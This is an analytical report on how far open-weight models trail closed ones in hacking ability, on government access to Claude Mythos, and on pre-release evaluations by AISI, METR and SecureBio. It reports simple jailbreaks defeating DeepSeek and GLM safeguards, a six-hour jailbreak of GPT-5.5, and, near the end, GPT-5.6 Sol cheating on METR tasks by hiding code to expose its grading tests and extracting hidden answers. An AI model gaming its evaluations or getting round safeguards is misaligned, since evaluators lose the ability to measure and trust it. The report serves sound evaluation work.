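AISI used little of this freedom. It did not need to remove refusals, because the models rarely refused. DeepSeek refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI retried them until the model complied. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of either model, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

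Extra effort would probably have raised the closed models' scores too, so its effect on the lag is uncertain. But an attacker can train an open model on hacking exercises without asking anyone, whereas he would need the developer's permission to train a closed one. AISI's scores are therefore a less reliable guide to the worst that people could do with open models than with closed ones.

The limit on tokens could also have distorted the comparison, because AISI has found in other work that raising such limits changes how capable models seem and how fast the frontier seems to move. But when AISI repeated this study's narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

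Models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help on a task that DeepSeek sometimes solves, but much less on a network where it keeps stalling at the same point.

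### How easily the safeguards give way

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but simple techniques for getting round refusals worked 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area. The techniques took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. One of them was already public and had worked on DeepSeek's previous model.

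These percentages measure how often the safeguards failed, not how much damage someone could do with the answers. Struppek and colleagues found that the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when its safeguards failed. A malicious user can therefore use most of V4-Pro's capabilities, but capability tests such as AISI's are needed to measure how extensive those are.

FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own service, which CAISI had left out of its evaluation. DeepSeek could still repair that service, but it can't repair the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

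FAR.AI did not try the same attacks on a closed model. Anthropic made such a comparison with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so the result needs independent confirmation. Closed models have weaknesses too. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its 2025 trends report that it had found some in every system it tested, although finding them in one model took experts 40 times as much effort as in another released six months earlier.

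### Why the published lags differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the time between the two dates as that day's lag.

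The measured lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these redraws. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag on the same data rose from four months to six.

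The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (released 7 August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (released 18 November 2025), which scored 153.5. Counting from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi had overtaken, gives a lag of more than eight months. AISI also counts from one release to another. Epoch counts from the last day before a better model came out, which gives about five months if Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to beat Kimi's score.

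Epoch also measures the gap in points and found an average of eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that much progress, twice Epoch's headline lag. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the generous rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's general index and his own rule, which counts the lag from the earliest date any closed model reached the open model's score. The table lists these estimates alongside the British and American government figures.

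| Source | Tasks | Open model | Closed models used for comparison | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several domains | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
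| CAISI, May 2026 | Several domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Trend of leading American models | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Best open models since 2023 | Leading models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best open model each day | Leading models | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Open models as a group | Closed models as a group | about 7 |
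| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 |

Five estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models range from 3.4 months to almost seven, and all five could be correct. AISI and CAISI each found it level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. It fell further behind when AISI tested it on a long attack and when CAISI added other subjects.

CAISI's eight-month estimate stands out from the others, but it is for an older and weaker model than GLM-5.2, and it includes private tests on which that model did badly. Epoch's four-month estimate may be too short because its index relies on public benchmarks. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. CAISI also compared American with Chinese developers rather than closed with open models, though for these two models the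 comparisons are largely the same.

All the figures leave out closed models that only their developers can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, which is another reason the true lag may be longer.

### The lag as a forecast

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. If open models trail by four to seven months, one of them should have matched those jumps between August and November 2026. The 2025 lag of six to ten months would put the date between October 2026 and February 2027.

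AISI said that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the spring jumps. This caution is reasonable because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had only matched closed models from before April, and a lag measured while progress was slower may not hold after a jump. If the new ability came from a method that open developers don't know, or from computing power they can't afford, they could take much longer to catch up.

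AISI promised to test Kimi K3 in the same way once its weights were public. Moonshot later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but AISI's blog listed no such test as of late October. UK AISI and CAISI had jointly assessed K3 in July, before the weights came out. Their assessment covers the simulated network but not the 70 narrow tasks, and it does not give K3's lag in months. K3 was well behind the best closed models at that point, including on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws.

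GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, is a better test of the forecast. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Anthropic then ran ExploitBench itself. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that chance could easily produce (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

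On this benchmark, an open model repeated the spring jump after four or five months, at the early end of the forecast. Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but no obvious commercial interest in reporting that one had nearly matched its own model.

Broader tests give a later date. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before the jump. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. Irregular first saw closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

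GLM-5.3 may be better at building exploits than at other hacking tasks. Axios reports that Chinese developers have been tuning their open models for cyber tasks. Memorization may also inflate some of its scores. When Irregular tested it on finding flaws planted in open-source programs, code memorized during training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so memorization casts doubt on the scores of both groups and does not necessarily shrink the gap between them.

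For a defender, the ExploitBench result matters more than the index, because an attacker needs only one model that is good at one kind of attack. Epoch AI has since reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Anyone who had planned in April for an open model with such abilities by August would have been right.

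The forecast also assumes that developers will publish what they build. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and a longer wait would have lengthened the measured lag without making the model weaker. Moonshot went further in October by removing material about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5 for a similar version without the restrictions. It still beat its predecessor, but nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

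A week earlier the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. If such rules cover open-weight models, or if other developers follow Moonshot, the lag in hacking could grow while the lag in mathematics or ordinary programming stays the same. Others might undo some of the filtering by training the published weights on hacking data. AISI found that risk in open protein models in October. Filtering their training data worked well, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training.

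## Claude Mythos: governments with access and governments without

Any government can download an open-weight model and test it. European governments wanted to know what Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, could do, but in April 2026 most of them had no way to try it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, because it believed the model's skill at finding software flaws could make large cyberattacks more likely. Under Project Glasswing, these partners would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that it did not name.

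Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise.

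Politico asked eight national cyber agencies elsewhere in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model works from the talks, but had not been able to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment, so Politico's survey may have missed some contacts with Anthropic.

Governments had two reasons to want access. They could find out what the model was able to do, which was AISI's purpose, and they could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, as the Glasswing partners did with theirs. A published evaluation can partly replace access for the first purpose, but a government needs the model itself to search its own software.

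### What AISI found

AISI began with short "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, as AISI reports in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On easier tasks it hardly stood out. It solved more than 85 per cent of the apprentice-level ones, roughly as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

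The models differed more clearly on the 32-step attack against the simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These averages don't show most of the change. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete attacks account for 96. The other seven attempts therefore averaged fewer than 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos usually stalled at about the same point as the older model, but when it got further it could take over the whole network. At a success rate of 30 per cent, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of completing at least one attack.

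Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which makes a success rate above 26 per cent unlikely.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic gave its partners this checkpoint, so anyone who read only AISI's April report was relying on results for an older version. But the newer checkpoint may not have been much better at this attack. The older one succeeded in three of ten attempts, and if the nine successes were divided at random between the two sets of attempts, a gap at least this large would appear 37 per cent of the time.

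Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, gives stronger evidence of a difference. The April checkpoint never completed it. AISI warned at the time that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the equipment. Within weeks, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which showed that the April failure was not a limit on Mythos.

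Even with access to Mythos, AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The later test of Kimi K3 had the same limit. A bank regulator in London therefore also had no direct answer about whether Mythos would succeed against a well-run bank. On the other hand, Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money might get further than AISI did.

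### A forecast from the older models

Suppose a German official had run AISI's tests in March 2026 on every model up to Opus 4.6. She would have found that the best model completed half of the network attack on average, and that none of the models she tested completed all of it. These results would have justified warning companies with weak defences, but not telling her minister that AI could not take over a company network.

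She could also have used AISI's trend. AISI measures hacking ability by a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, for 80 per cent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

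Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it should grow by a factor of 2^(2/4.7), or about 1.34, in two months. If it doubles every eight months, as the older estimate had it, the factor would be 1.19. The official would have expected the next leading model to handle tasks about a fifth to a third longer than Opus 4.6 could.

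To apply this to the network, she would have to make the crude assumption that each of the 32 steps takes equally long. The 16 steps that Opus 4.6 averaged would then take a human expert 10 of the 20 hours needed for all 32. Multiplying 10 hours by 1.34 gives 13.4 hours, or about 21.5 steps. AISI measured an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview.

The close match is partly luck, since steps differ in difficulty and a time horizon is not an average number of steps. The forecast of the average would still have misled her about the danger. On the same assumption, the average would reach 32 steps only after a full doubling, in late June on the faster trend or October on the slower one. She might have told her minister that a complete attack was still months away, but Mythos Preview completed three in April. The spread of Opus 4.6's ten attempts, especially the furthest one, would have been a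 better guide than their average.

On the short tasks for which AISI had calculated the trend, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did significantly better than a doubling every 4.7 months would predict. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. It also couldn't say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

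A careful official would have had some warning of this, because AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time by almost half in three months. The trend was too unstable to support a precise date. She could have told her minister to prepare for a complete attack that could come at any time, though she could not have said that one had already happened in a test.

### The European Union's wait

In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 tuned for cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without discussing access. The Commission had not yet decided who would use OpenAI's model.

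Some coverage, such as Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*, treated OpenAI's offer as if the EU already had the model. In early June, OpenAI opened a limited preview to approved European companies, governments and EU institutions, including the Commission's AI Office, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). That made the AI Office eligible, but there is no public confirmation that anyone at the Commission tested the model.

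Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May. At the start of June, the agency said it had received an offer but the two sides were still settling the conditions. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to European systems while the EU used Mythos. This was a reasonable worry for a cybersecurity agency, because a defender who runs a closed model on its own code usually has to send that code to the developer.

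The talks lasted until September. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI moved faster with its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA received about a week after launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

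On the public record, the Commission never obtained Mythos Preview, and nobody has confirmed that it used GPT-5.5-Cyber. ENISA, a separate EU agency, obtained a later Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 2 August, the Commission had gained a legal power to request access, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for ENISA's access.

The Decoder attributes the difference between Britain and the EU mainly to expertise. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, can pay above the usual government rates and had already tested models for several developers. The AI Office has more than 125 staff in all, but was still struggling to fill senior posts in autumn 2025. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, gave Politico a legal explanation, which was that Anthropic had no obligations to the EU yet because it had not put Mythos on the European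 market. Expertise probably helped AISI in April, but by September AISI had lost access to Anthropic's newest model while keeping all its staff, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

### American restrictions

The US government had begun to intervene in June, with an order on the 12th against foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for every customer, because it could not easily separate foreign users from American ones. The government later eased the order.

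A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 23 October, shows that the institute was also testing Mythos 5 in July.

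Meanwhile, the White House was setting up its own tests. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to assess, before public release, how well advanced American models can hack, and officials had completed it by early August. The framework is voluntary, so the government can't use it to compel companies to take part, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

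On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards than its public models have, to approved partners but not to AISI. This was the first time AISI had been left out of one of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had the model, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter that AISI lacked access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

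On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Anthropic appears to have complied, though it had also said it was working with the US government to widen access quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that the affected models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days before Politico's report.

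A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a few weeks earlier. US agencies may have tested Astra first, which would fit the official's account. If they didn't, the policy was newer or less consistent than he claimed.

The restriction seems to have been short. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. When Reuters repeated the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented. The reversal doesn't oblige companies to share their models, and neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said since whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

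| Model | AISI's access | The EU's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Tested two checkpoints | No reported access |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Tested GPT-5.5 | Offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May; use unconfirmed |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Before release; further tests in July | ENISA, by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Not at release; nothing reported since | None for ENISA |
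| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested before public release | ENISA, about a week after launch |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Reportedly withheld before release | No reported access |

### Security at home and exposure abroad

The White House wants American systems to be secure before it lets partners have the model, because a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to whoever has it until someone repairs them. Every new recipient also adds a place from which the model, or the flaws it has found, could leak. When Politico asked in May how the Commission would protect a model like Mythos, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

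The risk of leaks is a weak reason for excluding AISI. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, and one more government laboratory with a record of handling such models would have added little risk. A head start also lasts only until another company builds a comparable model. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network attack test in three of ten attempts.

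Britain argues that the risks cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone. Companies in London and Frankfurt run much of the same software as companies in New York, so a model that threatens one group threatens the other. The United States may also lose expertise by keeping AISI out. The Star puts AISI's government funding at £360 million, while CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year. A second laboratory can also catch the first one's mistakes.

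The effect on Britain depends on how long the American tests take. Britain loses little if they last a week and AISI then gets the model before release, but if they last until the day of release, AISI can't find problems while the developer can still fix them easily. The White House's stated aim of reviewing models first allows either outcome, so Britain would need an agreed time limit to know what it had been promised.

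In April, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. He wanted governments or other outsiders to have a way to examine the models. The events of September complicate his complaint, because a government intervened and fewer outsiders got access. British and European regulators are in a weak position whether Anthropic or the US government decides who gets access.

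### Working without the model

A government without access can start with the developer's system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the precautions it took. The developer knows its model better than anyone and can test versions that no outsider will see. But it also chooses which tests to run and report, and it can benefit from making the model look capable or safe.

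Anthropic said in April that Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws. The people who maintain a program can confirm that a flaw is real once Anthropic reports it to them, but they can't confirm a claim that the model is unable to do something, because that depends on how hard Anthropic tried to get the model to do it. By 1 June, Reuters was writing in *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*, carried by CNA, that fears of Mythos enabling attacks seemed overstated, but it gave no evidence. A government with only Anthropic's claims and press reports would have struggled to decide which to believe.

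AISI's report is better evidence, because AISI doesn't sell the model and states the number of attempts, the token limits and the missing defences. The report is enough to show a German or French official that an AI model can take over a weakly defended network. But other governments can't choose the tests. If Germany wants to know how the model would perform against the control systems in its own power stations, it has to rely on Britain's simulated ones being similar.

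Published figures can also be hard to interpret from outside. AISI first scored Mythos Preview at 73 per cent on expert tasks. In its later evaluation of GPT-5.5, according to Raconteur, Mythos scored 68.6 per cent on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4. AISI may have used different tasks, or the results may have varied between runs. A reader who compared Mythos's first score with GPT-5.5's score could conclude that Mythos was ahead, although GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher in AISI's direct comparison.

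That comparison led Raconteur to suggest that European institutions could protect themselves as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. GPT-5.5 is a good substitute for Mythos if the aim is to learn roughly what the best models can do, and a defender could use it to search for flaws. But Europeans knew the two models were similar only because AISI had tested both. The similarity also had limits, since only Mythos had completed Cooling Tower by May.

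Private companies can supply some of the missing evidence. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and found that it missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the programs' source code. These results complement AISI's, because XBOW measured how well the model finds flaws, while AISI used its network to test how a model combines many steps into an attack.

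Tests of older models are still useful, even though they did not reveal the jump in April. They show the minimum that AI can do, and they let one government check another's work. If Germany ran AISI's simulated network attack with Opus 4.6 and also got an average of about 16 steps, it would have good reason to trust the British result for Mythos. AISI would have to share the simulation, but that is easier to arrange than access to Anthropic's model.

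These substitutes may be enough for general advice. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep thorough logs, which any government could have advised without access to Mythos. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told Europe's banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", and he thought the lack of access made quick preparation more urgent.

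A government that relies on another state's evaluations also depends on that state's access. When AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, every country that had been reading its reports also lost its best outside source on the model. Germany's National Security Council has approved a national institute, and the industry association Bitkom wants it to follow the British model as closely as possible and pay enough to attract leading researchers, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI safety institute*. Such an institute could check British results and test whatever models it can get. But it would still need Anthropic's agreement, and probably Washington's, to examine the next Mythos before release.

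## Tests before release: the right model, seen briefly and from outside

Some outside evaluators test closed models before the public can use them. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. The evaluators usually get the model the company is about to release, or a version close to it. They send it tasks over the internet and have to finish testing within days or weeks.

METR, an independent research organisation, has tested many of these models for signs that AI could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. It concentrates on the risk that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the risk that a model acquires the resources it needs to run without human help and evades attempts to shut it down.

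### Measuring ability in hours

Like AISI in its hacking tests, METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon, here the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR times programmers on software tasks, then sets the model the same tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder for the model, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a human needs for a task, the probability of success is

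p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as an application of item response theory, the method behind CAISI's scores, with human time as an outside measure of difficulty. METR can therefore report ability in hours and minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

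A model can reliably do only tasks shorter than its horizon, though the two lengths are easy to confuse. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but reached 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, using natural logarithms. At that value, the model would fail about three in ten tasks that take a person an hour, but still complete about 36 per cent of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

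### Three weeks, two weeks and eight days

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results by 1 August, six days before the release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The author compiled these dates with Claude and checked only some of them, but the three-week figure comes from METR's own report.

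OpenAI gave METR two kinds of evidence that an ordinary customer lacks. One was GPT-5's raw reasoning traces, or chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. METR used another AI model to search these traces. It reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the search helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. The other was OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the extra access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than those of earlier models (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor a model one similar step beyond it was likely to pose either of the two dangers.

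The tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, and OpenAI changed the model during them. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected all its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, so it had about two days to collect the main results in that report.

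METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It judged the model a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend, partly because OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

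METR also used its results to forecast what OpenAI might build in the next six months. It extrapolated the company's past progress, allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models in-house 60 days before release, and took a pessimistic estimate from the resulting range. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for either danger. The forecast depends on the trend continuing, and METR said it couldn't rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power.

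SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had only eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, and six of those were weekdays. OpenAI gave it two checkpoints and switched off the filters that block biological content, but the models still had the refusals OpenAI had trained into them. The later checkpoint outscored all the human experts on tests of expert knowledge. On one set of practical tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

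SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get round the refusals. Both checkpoints differed slightly from the model OpenAI released on 23 April, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the public version.

CAISI and AISI had an advantage over SecureBio because OpenAI gave each of them two versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the launch and one that refused fewer requests. Ordinary users can't get the version with fewer refusals. CAISI found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that answers every request. In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The later figure of three in ten doesn't necessarily mean that the model had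 changed. If chance alone had divided the four successes between the two sets of attempts, a gap at least this large would appear 58 per cent of the time.

AISI's experts also tested the safeguards, and in six hours they found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks found in other outside testing. AISI had tested the right model, but it could not confirm that the public would get effective safeguards with it.

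METR had three weeks for its tests and SecureBio later had eight days, but they did different work, and METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The difference therefore does not show that companies are cutting the time for tests. Short tests are common at other companies too. miclchen reports that AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

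### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with its guardrails removed) and the raw reasoning traces. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, along with updated answers to METR's questions. METR (2026) does not say how long the test lasted. The main difficulty in the test was that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

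METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but for Sol it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

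| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval (hours) | What it assumes about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | Sol would have failed |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Sol would have done as well as it did on similar tasks without cheating |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Not given | Sol would have succeeded |

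An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating can change the estimate so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in four and cheats in the other three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the cheating attempts are excluded and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so the first two rates put it below 16 hours and the third puts it above.

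Counting cheating attempts as successes multiplies the estimated time horizon by at least 24 for Sol, but it had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found cheating in 14 of that model's 385 attempts, and counting those 14 as successes raised its horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

Sol's honest performance on the tasks where it cheated is missing data of the kind Manski describes. If METR assumes nothing about that performance, the estimate can lie anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, even before accounting for sampling error. The 71-hour figure falls between these bounds but needs the strongest assumption, that cheating is unrelated to whether Sol could have solved the task. If Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, the attempts without cheating overstate its ability, and 71 hours is too high.

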